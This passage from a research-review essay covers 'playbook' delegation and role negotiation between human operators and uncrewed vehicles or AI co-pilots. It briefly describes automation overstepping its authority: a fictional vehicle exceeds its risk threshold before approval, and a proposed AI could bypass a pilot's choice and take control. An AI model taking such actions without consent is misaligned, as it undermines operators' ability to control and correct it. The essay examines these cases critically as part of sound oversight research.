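Finally, the situation may change after the operator has called the right play. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) gives a fictional example in which an uncrewed ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier away from a battle. The trail is dustier than expected, and the vehicle makes an adjustment that adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time. This is within the limit the commander delegated, so the commander only has to acknowledge it. The vehicle also takes a detour that exceeds its risk threshold, and the commander approves it because it serves the purpose of the mission.

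The commander seems to approve the detour only after the vehicle has exceeded the threshold, though the story presents the detour as the kind of judgement a good human subordinate would show. If the threshold was meant as a stipulation, the vehicle should have reported that it could not comply and waited for an answer. If it was only a point at which the vehicle had to report, the commander needed to know that before sending the vehicle off with a wounded soldier.

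Researchers sponsored by the US Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate used the term "non-optimal play environment" for situations in which no play exists for the behaviour the operator needs, or the available plays fit badly. They drew up a taxonomy of such conditions and had explored some of them in three experiments by 2011. The term also covers changes after a play is called if no play suits the new situation, but it does not cover calling the wrong play when a good one was available.

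Separating gaps in the playbook from wrong calls seems sensible because the remedies differ. Writing another play can fix a gap, whereas a wrong call points to a problem with the display, the speech software or the operator's understanding of events. The distinction is less clear during a mission, because an operator whose play is going badly can't immediately tell whether a better one exists.

The Army-sponsored researchers accepted that plays help in the situations they were written for. They were more interested in whether relying on plays would hurt people's performance in other situations, and they named four ways it might: complacency, automation bias, expectation and loss of training.

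### Complacency

When automation has been reliable for a while, people become complacent and stop checking it carefully. Ruff and Calhoun describe signs of this in the Air Force simulation where participants assigned imaging tasks to several aircraft and then rerouted them. The routing software sometimes made mistakes, and with the more automated version, participants could miss one that came after a series of correct routes. They were more involved in the routing with the less automated version, and the software's reliability had less effect on their performance.

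Something similar might happen with a play that only partly fits. The faulty route appeared in the same form as the good ones, and participants only had to confirm its parameters. In the next experiment, the researchers had participants inspect the route on a map and judge whether it was appropriate.

An operator with imperfect automation can miss errors by trusting it or lose time by checking it. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, participants supervising one or three aircraft took longer to complete the routing task when automation was high, because they spent time verifying the software's answers. Displaying the reasons for a plan might reduce the time spent checking, though the aviators in Vogl and colleagues' study found that explanations added to their workload.

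Leaving part of the task with the person may help. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which pilots always did a tracking task and a monitoring task by hand, while a computer helped with targeting. In one condition, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. In another, the computer did the first two steps and the pilot released the weapon. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves.

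Designers usually reserve weapons release for a person on legal or moral grounds, and this experiment adds a practical reason. In the NASA play Prosecute Target, participants still had to fire the missile. The same idea might apply to plays that don't involve weapons. For example, the operator following the boat could decide when the second aircraft moves ahead of it, even if the software could decide this just as well.

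Another approach is to change the level of automation during the mission. Ruff and Calhoun describe software that did this based on people's performance. The first version tended to keep participants at high levels of automation, where complacency is more likely. The researchers then made it easier for the level to go down than up. Participants spent more time at lower levels, and analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

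It isn't clear why this worked. In a later experiment with 24 people, changes were based on performance for one group and only on elapsed time for the other. The groups' performance did not differ significantly, so the changes themselves may have kept people alert. However, the first group also had significantly more changes, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Playbook software could similarly hand a sub-task back to the operator now and then, but Billings and Woods warned against unrequested handovers.

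### Automation bias

Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite other evidence that it is wrong. Rovira and colleagues' battlefield simulation showed that bad advice can be harmful, especially when it comes from software that is usually right.

Calling plays should give some protection against overreliance on the software, because the person decides what kind of action is needed before the software offers anything. But the software then fills in the details. IMPACT, for example, recommends a vehicle for each play. An operator who has accepted many good recommendations may also accept one that sends a daylight camera into fog, even when the weather report is on the next screen.

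The risk is greater when software selects the play, as in the "play delegation" level that van Tuijn and colleagues describe. Software that ranks a fixed set of plays will always put one at the top, even if none suits the situation, and the operator may reasonably assume that the top play is a good one. A simple precaution would be to let the software report that no play fits well. This requires a measure of fit, which will be least reliable in situations its designers never considered.

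People also differ in how much they leave to the software. In another of the Air Force experiments, participants could choose the level of automation for analysing images. More extraverted participants tended strongly to choose the highest level, at which the software acted on its recommendation unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted participants chose a level at which the software needed their consent. If this holds for plays, two operators with the same playbook could run quite different risks when they choose their own settings.

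### False expectations

One of the main advantages of a play is that everyone on the team knows what to expect from its familiar name. This becomes a disadvantage when the expectation is wrong. For example, in every rehearsal of the play for following a boat, the second aircraft has flown ahead of the boat. In the harbour it can't, so it does something else that the play allows. The operator is busy with the other aircraft and wrongly assumes that the second one is ahead of the boat.

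The mode errors in the Air Force simulation were a similar problem, but with a play, the operator can be wrong about what the aircraft will do as well as how much freedom they have.

Miller suggests catching some of these mismatches by having the machine check with the supervisor before it carries out an order that conflicts with a normally shared assumption. For example, an aircraft that could complete a task but might not return should report this and ask for confirmation. The machine should not simply refuse, because a military supervisor may intend to risk the aircraft.

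A designer can't list every such assumption. Miller points out that as instructions become more complete, delegation turns into programming, and the programmer has to foresee every interaction, contingency and way of failing. Fail-safe behaviours provide a second line of defence by limiting the damage from problems that nobody foresaw in detail. Miller cites oil refineries and nuclear power plants, where complicated control systems carry out an operator's command within limits built into the plant and its software.

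Fail-safes can surprise an operator. An aircraft that flies to a set point when it loses its control signal may be much safer than one that carries on, but it also leaves the play. If the play needs four aircraft and the software does not tell the operator at once that one has left, the other three may continue without it.

### Loss of manual skill

Operators who rarely steer vehicles may get worse at it. After a year of working like the IMPACT operators, someone would be very good at calling plays but would have had little practice at anything else.

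In Shively's example, a person supervises several delivery drones, ordering most changes through plays or small corrections and taking physical control only in abnormal conditions. The arrangement makes sense, but it means people fly by hand only in the hardest cases, after a long time without doing so.

A laboratory experiment lasting a few hours can't show whether operators who rely on plays lose their skill with the manual controls, because the participants have only just learned to use them. That would take a study that followed operators for months. The obvious precaution is regular practice without plays, including taking over a vehicle halfway through a play. Any estimate of the labour a playbook saves should account for this training time.

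### A surprise that required manual control

Shaw and colleagues reported an experiment in 2010 that tested whether plays slow people down when something unexpected happens. The team included Miller, Parasuraman and Fern, so some of the people who had developed and tested playbooks were looking for weak points in them.

Participants supervised three simulated uncrewed aircraft through an interface with three levels of delegation. An unexpected event then required manual control. People responded fastest when they had the highest-level plays and could also revert to manual control, which is evidence against the concern that access to high-level plays makes people rigid.

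One likely explanation is that plays kept the other aircraft busy. An operator who has given each aircraft a long task can leave two of them alone while controlling the third by hand, whereas one who gives only small orders has to keep returning to all three and may be in the middle of an order when something unexpected happens. This would fit what Goodrich and colleagues found with their Tetris players.

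Shaw and colleagues' finding, like the RoboFlag results, supports an interface that offers both plays and manual control.

The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the fear, that people with plays will be slow to take over when they have to. But a single unexpected event is a weak test of rigidity in general. Researchers can fully surprise a participant only once, because after that the person is watching for another surprise. Each participant therefore provides one response to one kind of event, and response times vary a lot between people.

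The event also required manual control, so persisting with a play would not have dealt with it. Rigidity is more of a concern when a familiar play nearly works. To test that, researchers could give people a play that has worked twenty times, change the situation so that it does only three-quarters of the job, and measure how long they keep using it. They would also need to measure the quality of the eventual solution, since a fast response can be a bad one. The routing errors that Ruff and Calhoun describe are closer to this situation, and people with high automation did miss mistakes there. The two results are compatible, since people may easily abandon a play that obviously doesn't work but struggle to notice when one is slightly wrong.

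The results of such experiments may also not fully apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning looked at the 18 studies in a 2014 meta-analysis of research on levels of automation and found that only four included non-students. One of those four used military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. They argue that this evidence does not support applying the results to complex work. Their criticism concerns levels of automation in general, but it is also relevant to playbook research, which has often relied on small groups of inexperienced people. Experienced operators would probably be better at manual control than novices, but they would also have had longer to get used to their plays.

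### Repairing a play during the mission

When a play fits badly, an operator can have options between accepting it and steering everything by hand. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, argued that people should have as much flexibility with automation as a supervisor has in instructing, managing, redirecting and overriding well-trained human subordinates. Because machines did not understand language as people do, they had to find other ways to provide that flexibility. They spent several years designing and evaluating such methods for pilots who control several remotely piloted systems.

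**Adding a stipulation** is usually the quickest fix. If the operator knows about the harbour before calling the play, excluding the aircraft that can't go there takes only a moment. According to Miller, who doesn't give specific times, calling a play as it stands is extremely fast, giving more detailed instructions takes longer, and reviewing or negotiating the plan takes longer still. The extra time gives the supervisor a better understanding of what the subordinate will do, and sometimes a better plan.

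Stipulations narrow the range of acceptable plans, so they help when a play allows something unsuitable. They can't add something the play lacks, however much time the operator has. The operator could forbid the aircraft to fly low over the people in the water, but no stipulation will turn a play for following a boat into a rescue. Too many stipulations can also leave the planner with no workable plan.

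A person can override one vehicle while the rest of the play keeps running. Young and Kott describe a more planned version, in which the person reviews a play's tasks, chooses which to control personally, and delegates the rest to the robots. Giving the order should take only two or three seconds, based on Squire and colleagues' figures for manual control.

Before giving a sensible order, though, the operator has to work out where the vehicle is and what its camera is showing. Ruff and Calhoun describe a display that helps with this when the operator switches aircraft. It moved out to a computer-generated view from about 12,000 feet above the new aircraft and then down into its camera picture, rather than cutting straight from one camera to the other. The fully automatic version took seven and a half seconds. In another version, people could move the high view around and start the descent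 themselves.

The transition delayed the new picture but helped people make better decisions about where to move the camera, and the results favoured letting them control the high view. A delay of seven and a half seconds takes up an eighth of the minute the operator has before the boat disappears. It may still be worthwhile, because someone who gets the picture instantly but points the camera the wrong way will lose more time than that.

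Overriding one vehicle also affects the others. If the software doesn't adjust the play, the vehicle leaves a gap, but if it does, the other three may move unexpectedly. The operator needs to know which will happen before taking control of the vehicle, and the software should respond the same way every time.

**Editing the play while it runs** avoids that problem, because the software can change the whole team's plan together. Shively compares this to a quarterback calling signals to adjust a play. Changing one detail, as IMPACT allowed, should take less thought than choosing a new play. But the vehicles keep moving while the operator edits, so the new plan may start from outdated positions. If the operator has to confirm the change, the old plan continues until they do. If they forget the confirmation window, as happened in the IMPACT experiment, the aircraft would keep following a plan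 that no longer fits.

The machine can make some corrections without help. In the third experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, a robot that stopped moving could back away from the nearest obstacle and then continue. This takes none of the operator's time, and they think it contributed to the robots' better performance. They also warn that a robot may change its behaviour when it shouldn't. Such changes can reduce or cancel the benefit of automatic ones, just as false alarms can make a warning system much less useful.

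**Building a new play from an old one** is the only one of these repairs that can add something the playbook lacks. In Miller's example, a quarterback calls a Hail Mary but plans to fake the pass and run with the ball. Because the team already knows the play, the quarterback only has to describe the difference. For the people in the water, an operator might start with the play for searching the coast, shrink the search to a small circle, and add a task for one aircraft to guide a lifeboat to the spot.

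Composing a play from existing parts takes more thought than the other repairs, because the operator has to check that the parts work together. A planner like the one Miller and colleagues designed in 2002 could do some of the checking, but only for tasks already in its model. If nobody has described how to guide a lifeboat, the operator will have to guide it with waypoints. Aldridge and colleagues' estimate of programming time shows why the parts have to exist beforehand. Even with all the parts ready, composing a play is more realistic for a search that will last an hour than for a boat that will be out of sight in a minute. The operator could save the new play for next time, ideally after somebody has tested it in a simulator.

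### Moving between levels of control

Manual control and a full play are ends of a range. Shively's slides include a 2014 scheme from Draper with two levels in between, and apply the same idea to delivery drones.

| Level | Remotely piloted aircraft | Delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The pilot flies with stick and throttle | A person takes physical control in abnormal conditions |
| Intermediate | The pilot uses stick and throttle to draw the path for the near future | Move 25 feet to the left before dropping the package |
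| Lower-level play | A spoken command starts a short, simple manoeuvre | Reroute to a new delivery point |
| Higher-level play | A spoken command starts planning with the automation, which then carries out the steps | Reroute to avoid high winds |

The Air Force researchers called the intermediate level for aircraft the "noodle" because the path appears on the map as a bendable line extending from the aircraft's nose. It is useful when no play fits but the operator can see where one aircraft should go. Ruff and Calhoun report a small experiment in which people usually drew a path in less than a minute. The researchers compared this with the time needed to fly the path and estimated that the method would save 90 per cent of the operator's attention in typical operations. At that rate, a ten-minute path would take about one minute to draw.

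The estimate is hypothetical, and it measures attention saved over the whole flight, not how soon the aircraft responds. If a drawing takes most of a minute, it is too slow to catch a boat that will disappear in that time. It would be more useful for sending one aircraft on a long, awkward route round the harbour while the operator looks after the other three.

Nineteen operators of uncrewed aircraft evaluated storyboards and a demonstration simulation of FLEX-IT, a prototype with several such levels. Their ratings and comments were encouraging, and they thought it offered intuitive ways to work with the automation and smooth movement between levels. The researchers then extended the design to several aircraft and had pilots and gamers use it for 90 minutes while thinking aloud. The results were again promising, but both groups' comments showed that the interface needed to be more flexible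 and easier to use. These evaluations show that people liked the idea, but not how fast someone can abandon a failing play and take over at a lower level.

Choosing a level of automation can slow operators down. In one Air Force experiment, people set the level of automation for image analysis themselves in some trials, while software set it in others. When people controlled the level, they took slightly longer on average to analyse images but were slightly better at a separate task of detecting changes, perhaps because deciding how much to delegate kept them more alert. The result suggests that an operator who often changes levels will lose a little speed on the main task but may be more likely to notice when a play no longer fits.

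How much time an operator loses by returning to manual control also depends on the controls. Shively reports a NASA test of three ways for pilots of uncrewed aircraft to carry out instructions from air traffic control: stick and throttle, an autopilot that accepted quick inputs, and waypoints alone. Pilots with only waypoints took significantly longer to comply and did worse on every part of the response measured. In several of the playbook experiments, "manual control" meant setting waypoints. An operator who abandons a play in an emergency may need something faster, such as a command to turn now and sort out the route later. Switching back to automation has to be quick as well. Shively's slides on the faults of operator interfaces of the time include an interface that needed 22 keystrokes to turn on the autopilot.

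## Is it better to agree on roles as events unfold?

Overriding one aircraft, editing a play and building a new play from old parts all start from roles that somebody assigned earlier. A team could instead agree on roles when something happens. This would suit the operator who finds people in the water and has no play for a rescue, but the team would have to discuss roles during the emergency, when the operator has the least time for it.

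Teams can settle roles during a mission in several ways. In real-time negotiation, the person and the machine agree on who does what by making offers that either can accept, reject or counter. In machine-initiated reallocation, the software reassigns tasks by itself, as in adaptive automation. In continuous joint replanning, the software keeps producing new plans for the whole team, and the person accepts, rejects or changes them.

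These methods overlap with each other and with plays. An adaptive system that asks before taking over a task is conducting one round of negotiation. An IMPACT operator who swaps the recommended vehicle before clicking the check mark is negotiating a detail of a play. In practice, the methods differ in who can start a change and whether it takes effect before the other side agrees.

### Losing one of four aircraft

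Suppose four aircraft are following the boat near a harbour. One tracks it, one flies ahead of it, one watches the harbour mouth and one searches the water behind it. The aircraft ahead of the boat then turns for home because its engine is beginning to fail.

If the play's designer anticipated this, the play already specifies a replacement. The aircraft at the harbour mouth moves in front of the boat, and the one behind widens its search. Depending on its authority, the software makes the change and reports it, or waits for the operator's approval.

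In a negotiation, the software might propose the same replacement. The operator refuses, because the boat could slip into the harbour, and suggests the aircraft searching behind. The software replies that this aircraft has fuel for only 20 more minutes. The operator proposes using it for 15 minutes and then swapping it with the one at the harbour mouth, and the software agrees.

The counts below include the report of the engine fault and the orders to the two aircraft that change jobs. The timings are invented and allow one second for each message, sent one at a time, and five seconds for each operator decision.

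| | Messages | Operator's decisions | Time until both aircraft have their orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play: software acts, then reports | 4 | 0 | 3 s |
| Play: operator approves the change | 5 | 1 | 10 s |
| Negotiation: operator accepts the first proposal | 5 | 1 | 10 s |
| Negotiation: operator makes a counter-proposal | 8 | 2 | 18 s |

If the first proposal is accepted, negotiation takes no longer than approving a change from a play. The other eight seconds came from the disagreement, and the operator had a good reason to disagree. The quickest method would have taken three seconds but left the harbour mouth unwatched. The operator could have had both speed and coverage by ruling that out when calling the play, but would have had to think of the harbour in advance.

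The table also assumes that the operator reads the proposal at once. If the operator is busy elsewhere for 40 seconds, every method takes 40 seconds longer except the one that needs no answer. Most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's fan-out experiment came from operators who had not noticed that an aircraft needed them, so this delay could easily matter more than the number of messages. If nobody anticipated the loss of an aircraft, the play saves no time, and the operator has to repair the play or discuss roles.

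Joint replanning deals with the loss of a vehicle differently. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) tested a system in which the operator approves a list of tasks without assigning them to particular vehicles. The vehicles divide the tasks among themselves and can swap them without the operator's approval. If one vehicle were lost, the others could in principle take over its tasks, and the operator would have to make a decision only if the list itself had to change. If the vehicles lose contact with the operator, and so cannot negotiate, they can still follow the last approved plan.

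This is more complicated with real vehicles. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) reports outdoor flights with a system in which the person and the software made the schedule together, and examines how vehicle failures and an uncertain environment affected the system.

### How much do the two sides have to share?

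Both sides need the same definition of a task to negotiate over it. The psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc, who studied how air traffic controllers cooperate with machines, argued that this makes allocating tasks more demanding than it looks. He contrasted allocating tasks with delegating functions. A function here is a piece of work that is part of many different tasks, such as keeping a camera on a point or calculating a heading. This is a narrower sense than in the term "function allocation".

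When people and machines divide up tasks, they need to break the work down in the same way. Suppose the operator counts reading the name on a boat's hull as part of following the boat, but the software's version of the task doesn't include it. They can agree that the software will follow the boat, both keep to the agreement, and still leave the name unread. Explicitly delegating a function requires less shared understanding. The instruction "Keep the camera on that boat" works even if the software has no information about the mission's purpose, because the operator keeps track of everything else.

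Hoc's argument counts more heavily against negotiating from scratch than against plays. Plays hand over whole tasks and depend on a shared task model, but designers build that model before the mission. People who negotiate over tasks need the same model, and if they don't have one they must produce it while the boat is getting away. Where nobody has built a model, the argument favours small, explicit requests. But an operator with four aircraft who delegates one function at a time must make so many requests that the work is close to manual control again.

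### What the airline pilots compared

The evidence so far is indirect, because no experiment appears to have compared calling a play with negotiating roles using the same people, vehicles and software for both. A fair test would also need some events that the plays cover and some that they don't, since the better approach probably depends on the mix.

The study that sounds closest to a direct comparison is an evaluation that Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa published in 2021. It concerned single-pilot operations, an idea for future airline flights in which an autonomous system would replace the second pilot. Twenty pilots used a playbook to call and modify plays together with an autonomous co-pilot. The abstract reports that the pilots "preferred" the playbook for better collaboration, but it doesn't name an alternative.

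Two of the researchers later described the aims more fully in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2023). The pilots used a prototype cockpit in a flight simulator, and one objective was to compare their experience of it with working in an all-human crew. The comparison was therefore with another human pilot, not with a machine that lacked plays or one that could negotiate. Some pilots changed their view of working with an autonomous co-pilot, but they still said they would rather fly with a person.

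The participants' comments are more useful here than their preference. They were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible, and they relied on the playbook to see what the co-pilot was doing and why. They didn't expect their workload to be much higher than on a two-pilot flight. But they wanted the co-pilot to take a fuller part in decisions, as a human colleague would, and Tokadlı and colleagues concluded from the interviews that human-like communication is critical. So after using plays, the participants wanted more discussion as well. None of them had tried a co-pilot that could argue back, and they might have liked it less than they expected.

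Another difficulty that came up in the researchers' interviews with licensed pilots is that pilots might at first find it hard to assess a machine's judgement. In a two-pilot crew, each pilot can assume a certain level of judgement in the other because of their training. The difficulty matters more for negotiation than for plays, since anyone who receives a counter-proposal has to decide quickly whether it is good.

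Tokadlı and Dorneich also summarise an experiment relevant to coordinating through conversation. Forty-four people ran a simulated Mars station with a software assistant. One version of the assistant communicated through a single panel of text and sound, while the other gave the same information and also showed its actions graphically across the screen. People resolved problems faster with the single panel when they had little to do, but faster with the graphics under a heavy load, apparently because they did not have to work out what the assistant was doing. The experiment involved no plays, but it suggests that a running dialogue is a poor main channel when people are busy, which is when roles tend to need changing.

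### Bargaining for more time

The clearest evidence on the downsides of negotiating comes from an experiment that Cummings and Mitchell also used for their work on fan-out. Their paper *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* describes a feature that let participants ask for a later time to attack a target, for example because an aircraft was running late or to spread out a busy period. The answer arrived in a chat window. A request made at least 15 minutes before the deadline was almost certain to be approved, but one made just before it had no chance.

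Unexpected events created many occasions for bargaining, with seven in the quieter session and 13 in the busier one. They included new threats, new targets and failures that could force an aircraft to return to base. In the busier session, some events came in groups of two or three within a minute.

One group's software highlighted future busy periods and recommended ways around them. In the busier half-hour, participants in that group made an average of 27 requests, or one every 67 seconds, while those who had only a table of times made five. The group with recommendations also scored significantly lower in that session than each of the other three groups, whose scores did not differ significantly. Cummings and Mitchell attributed the lower scores mainly to the requests, which added work for people who already had too much. Under pressure, participants also treated a possible bottleneck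 15 minutes away as if it were as certain as one in the next five minutes, which helps explain why they fixated on the schedule.

This is only a limited warning about negotiation. All four groups could ask for delays, but the people with the plain table rarely did and coped no worse than most. The problems seem to have come from combining an easy way to renegotiate with a display that kept showing reasons to do so. The groups were also very small, and they were negotiating timing with an outside agency, whereas a team settling its roles would be negotiating with its own machines.

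The experiment also showed how people behave when they can no longer keep up. One participant dealt with only two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, missed six, and left one aircraft circling for nearly five minutes before noticing. Concentrating on fewer aircraft worked better, but it is possible only if the others can continue without the operator's input. An aircraft in the middle of a long play can do so, but it may not be able to if it is waiting for the operator to decide who should take over the next task.

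### How often should software propose a new plan?

Planning software can find a slightly better plan every few seconds, so somebody has to decide how many of these plans to show the operator. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds with a simulated team of different uncrewed vehicles. At each interval, the software could prompt the operator to compare the current plan with a new one, which the operator could accept, reject or try to modify.

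Frequent prompts could overload operators and hurt performance. About 35 per cent of participants said the planner frustrated them. Those who went along with the prompts did better, with less work, than those who ignored them. But the prompts may not have been good for everyone, because Cummings and colleagues also found that people with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software, and such people might have done well anyway.

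In the follow-up, Clare, Maere and Cummings gave 29 people a dial that let them set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. Each person did three 15-minute missions, which started with the dial at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They searched for hidden targets, tracked them, and approved attacks on hostile ones. People moved the dial in 54 of the 87 missions.

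| Starting interval | Median of the average intervals people chose | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 30 s | Fewest targets found, and least time spent tracking them |
| 45 s | 45 s | Most hostile targets destroyed |
| 120 s | 93 s | Better than 30 s at finding and tracking targets |

With the dial, workload no longer differed between the starting intervals, but performance still did. Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, because participants tended to choose settings close to the one they started with. Yet participants opened the plan comparison equally often, on average, whatever the starting interval, and the intervals they chose did not correlate with performance. It is therefore hard to tell how the initial setting harmed performance. Perhaps a burst of prompts in the first few minutes disrupted the search when it mattered most, but the experiment can't confirm this.

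A default can shape a mission even when the operator is free to change it, but designers should not assume that 45 seconds is the right interval for other systems. Both experiments also limited proposals by time, and it might be better to limit them by importance. The loss of an aircraft warrants an immediate interruption, but a route that saves ten seconds probably never does.

Human guidance can still improve the software's planning. In an experiment with the same general kind of planner, Cummings, How and colleagues found that it raised the system's performance by up to 50 per cent. That is the best case, but the gain is large enough to justify some interruptions. Joint replanning could also involve less frequent and more useful input. Clare and colleagues studied operators who changed the criteria the scheduling software used to judge plans. An operator who tells the planner once that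 tracking matters more than searching may not need to correct the balance in each new plan.

### When the aircraft offers to take over

Recent work in military aviation has mostly tested the simplest kind of negotiation, in which the machine offers to take a task and the pilot says yes or no. To test this, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, built a simulator called STAR-SKY, in which the participant flies a Rafale fighter, strikes several ground targets, refuels in the air, and must avoid missile defences and forbidden airspace. In the first trials, participants flew with no assistance, with an autopilot they switched on themselves, or with an AI system that recommended taking over and could fly the aircraft to its next goal.

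| | No assistance | Pilot switches on autopilot | AI offers to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 64.4% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Strikes missed | 33.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Mission time | 10.4 min | 10.5 min | 9.3 min |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

Results were best on every row when the AI made offers, but the trials can't show that the offers caused this. The AI could do more than the autopilot, so people might have done just as well by switching it on themselves. The paper lists the sessions in a fixed order, with the AI last in each round of three. If everyone flew in that order, they had more practice at the same mission by the time they reached the AI. The numbers also seem to come from very few people. Allowing for rounding, the workload averages are all multiples of one eighth, as they would be if four people had flown each version twice.

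The Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues is stronger evidence in favour of asking, because it compared the same automation taking over and waiting for consent. The aviators were in the best state overall when the software asked first and kept its display plain, and in the worst when it took over by itself and explained what it was doing. Vogl and colleagues recommend giving explanations selectively or on request, so a machine that negotiates with a pilot should probably make a short offer first and give its reasons if the pilot asks.

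A pilot may not have time to consent to a change of roles. Paul and colleagues say that their system could in future bypass the pilot's choice and take control in critical situations where a person can't decide quickly enough. The machine would then be reallocating tasks without negotiation. The same issue arises in single-pilot airliners. Tokadlı and Dorneich want the autonomous co-pilot to check whether the pilot is incapacitated or performing badly. If so, they want the team to reconsider who does what. The rules for that handover have to be set before the flight.

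### Can machines negotiate now?

For most of the history of playbooks, a simple objection to negotiating roles was that machines couldn't do it. In 2013, Miller and colleagues looked for other forms of flexible delegation because machines did not understand language as people do. Without language, a machine can offer a plan and register a yes or a no, but it can understand little of a reply like "use the other one, I need this one at the harbour".

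Language models have overturned this objection. In RoCo, several of them control robot arms and negotiate a joint plan in conversation, and a conventional motion planner then checks that the robots can carry it out. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), robots of different types introduce themselves, and each proposes a way to divide the work and writes a campaign speech to become leader. Their instructions are to work in parallel and use each robot's special abilities, such as by sending flying robots to explore high places.

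*HEROIC* (2026) points out that RoCo and similar methods assume a known environment and use the language model to solve the problem only once. Such methods would be little help if an engine began to fail mid-mission. HEROIC's robots work in places they have not seen before, use ordinary language to share what they learn, and divide the work according to what each can physically perceive.

These examples involve only machines communicating with each other, but people can take part too. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), a person gives new tasks in natural language to a team of ground and flying robots during the mission. Earlier inspection systems needed someone to specify what to inspect before the robots started. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator can write one sentence asking for some houses to be checked because one may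 be on fire. Several drones then inspect them, and the system returns the locations and pictures of any incidents. Trials with one to five drones produced a simple rule for predicting how long a mission will take, which lets an operator decide how many to send.

That rule restores some, but not all, of the predictability that people get from a familiar play. An operator who calls a play has usually seen the plan before, whereas a plan that software has just written is new and needs checking. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), for example, a language model splits the operator's command into parallel jobs such as mapping, searching and relaying signals. It then writes the code for the drones, gives its reasoning, and waits until a person has validated the result.

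Operators' workload with this system was 28.3 per cent on a standard questionnaire. That is fairly low, but a workload score doesn't measure whether people would notice a bad plan. Someone with a minute to act may approve a plan after reading only its first line.

Software can do part of the checking. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal notation for what must happen and in what order. The logic makes the plans checkable, and a scheduler assigns the work and handles disruptions. In simulations with more than 40 robots, task success was 26 per cent higher than with the best existing methods, and the robots completed 132 per cent more tasks. Each mission had 41 tasks in 11 minutes, or one every 16 seconds. No operator could discuss every task at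 that rate, however fluent the machine, so in Chen and colleagues' approach, planning includes determining when a person needs to validate something or step in.

Formal checks, like the "provably correct" plans of 2002, are reliable only if the stated requirements are right. Hoc's problem also remains in a new form. A language model can usually infer from ordinary speech how a person breaks down a task, which saves a lot of preparation. When it infers wrongly, the misunderstanding may go unnoticed because the model's reply will sound reasonable. Asking the model to list the jobs and who will do each one is an easy way to check.

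So machines' inability to negotiate is no longer a good reason to prefer plays. The remaining reasons concern the person, who still has to read a proposal, judge it and answer it while doing something else. Research on language models has hardly tested these reasons. *UAV-SwarmAgent* involved no human participants, and its ideas about operators are hypotheses for a later study. The gains Chen and colleagues report are over other software. An experiment in which operators had both a good playbook and a fluent negotiating partner, and then lost an aircraft, would be more informative than another comparison between planners.

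### Plays first, talk for the exceptions

A team can combine both methods, using plays to set the starting roles and discussing changes only when those roles stop working.

*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026) combines pre-specified plays with decisions made as events unfold, with a language model in charge. The model starts with a mission statement, a partial map and a description of the team, including its basic tasks and ready-made protocols for several robots. It hands parts of the mission to these protocols, much as an operator calls plays. It also sees how out of date its information is, which leads the team to revisit areas it has already covered. Tasks and events trigger new prompts to the model. This is closer to rationing interruptions by importance than the timed prompts of 2010 were, although here a language model receives the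 interruptions.

A team with a human operator could act on the play first and negotiate afterwards. When the aircraft in front of the boat turns back, the one at the harbour mouth takes its place within three seconds and the software reports the change. The operator objects and asks for the other aircraft, and they work out the fuel problem together. The discussion takes as long as before, but a replacement is already on its way. The drawback is that nobody watches the harbour mouth for perhaps a quarter of a minute.

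Acting before agreeing makes sense only for changes that the team can reverse, such as moving an aircraft away from the harbour mouth. Irreversible actions, such as dropping a bomb, need agreement first, and the machine must treat silence as a refusal. For a routine swap, treating silence as consent would be more sensible, since a busy operator will often not reply.

The time available for an answer also differs widely between missions. Tokadlı and Dorneich note that a message between Earth and Mars can take 20 minutes each way, so a crew's proposal and mission control's reply could take 40 minutes, and a single counter-proposal would double that. In an emergency, a crew would have to rely on roles already agreed with Earth and negotiate only with the people or machines on board.

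Negotiated exceptions can also improve the playbook. If operators keep refusing to move the aircraft from the harbour mouth, the designers can change the replacement specified in the play so that later operators won't need to argue about it. This requires a record of what people refused and why. A conversation in ordinary language provides that record with almost no extra work, unlike a series of mouse clicks.

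## Do plays suit pilots who command uncrewed combat aircraft?

Unlike the operator with the vanishing boat, a fighter pilot who commands uncrewed aircraft also has to fly a fighter, and may have only seconds to act instead of a minute. The US Air Force is buying uncrewed aircraft for fighter pilots to command. These Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCAs, are jet drones that accompany crewed fighters and can carry sensors, jammers or missiles.

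Plays suit a busy cockpit in most respects. But an enemy can study the plays, and the drone's software may find a better action that the play doesn't allow.

### Why the cockpit is a hard case

Before the Air Force had any of these drones, Penney (2022) set out in *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* what pilots would need from them. Enemies will attack the data links, so the drones have to keep working when the links are down. Pilots need to tighten or loosen their control as their own workload changes, and managing the drones must not keep pilots from their main job. Penney cites industry studies that suggest six or seven drones for each crewed aircraft. By comparison, IMPACT's operators managed twelve vehicles from a desk.

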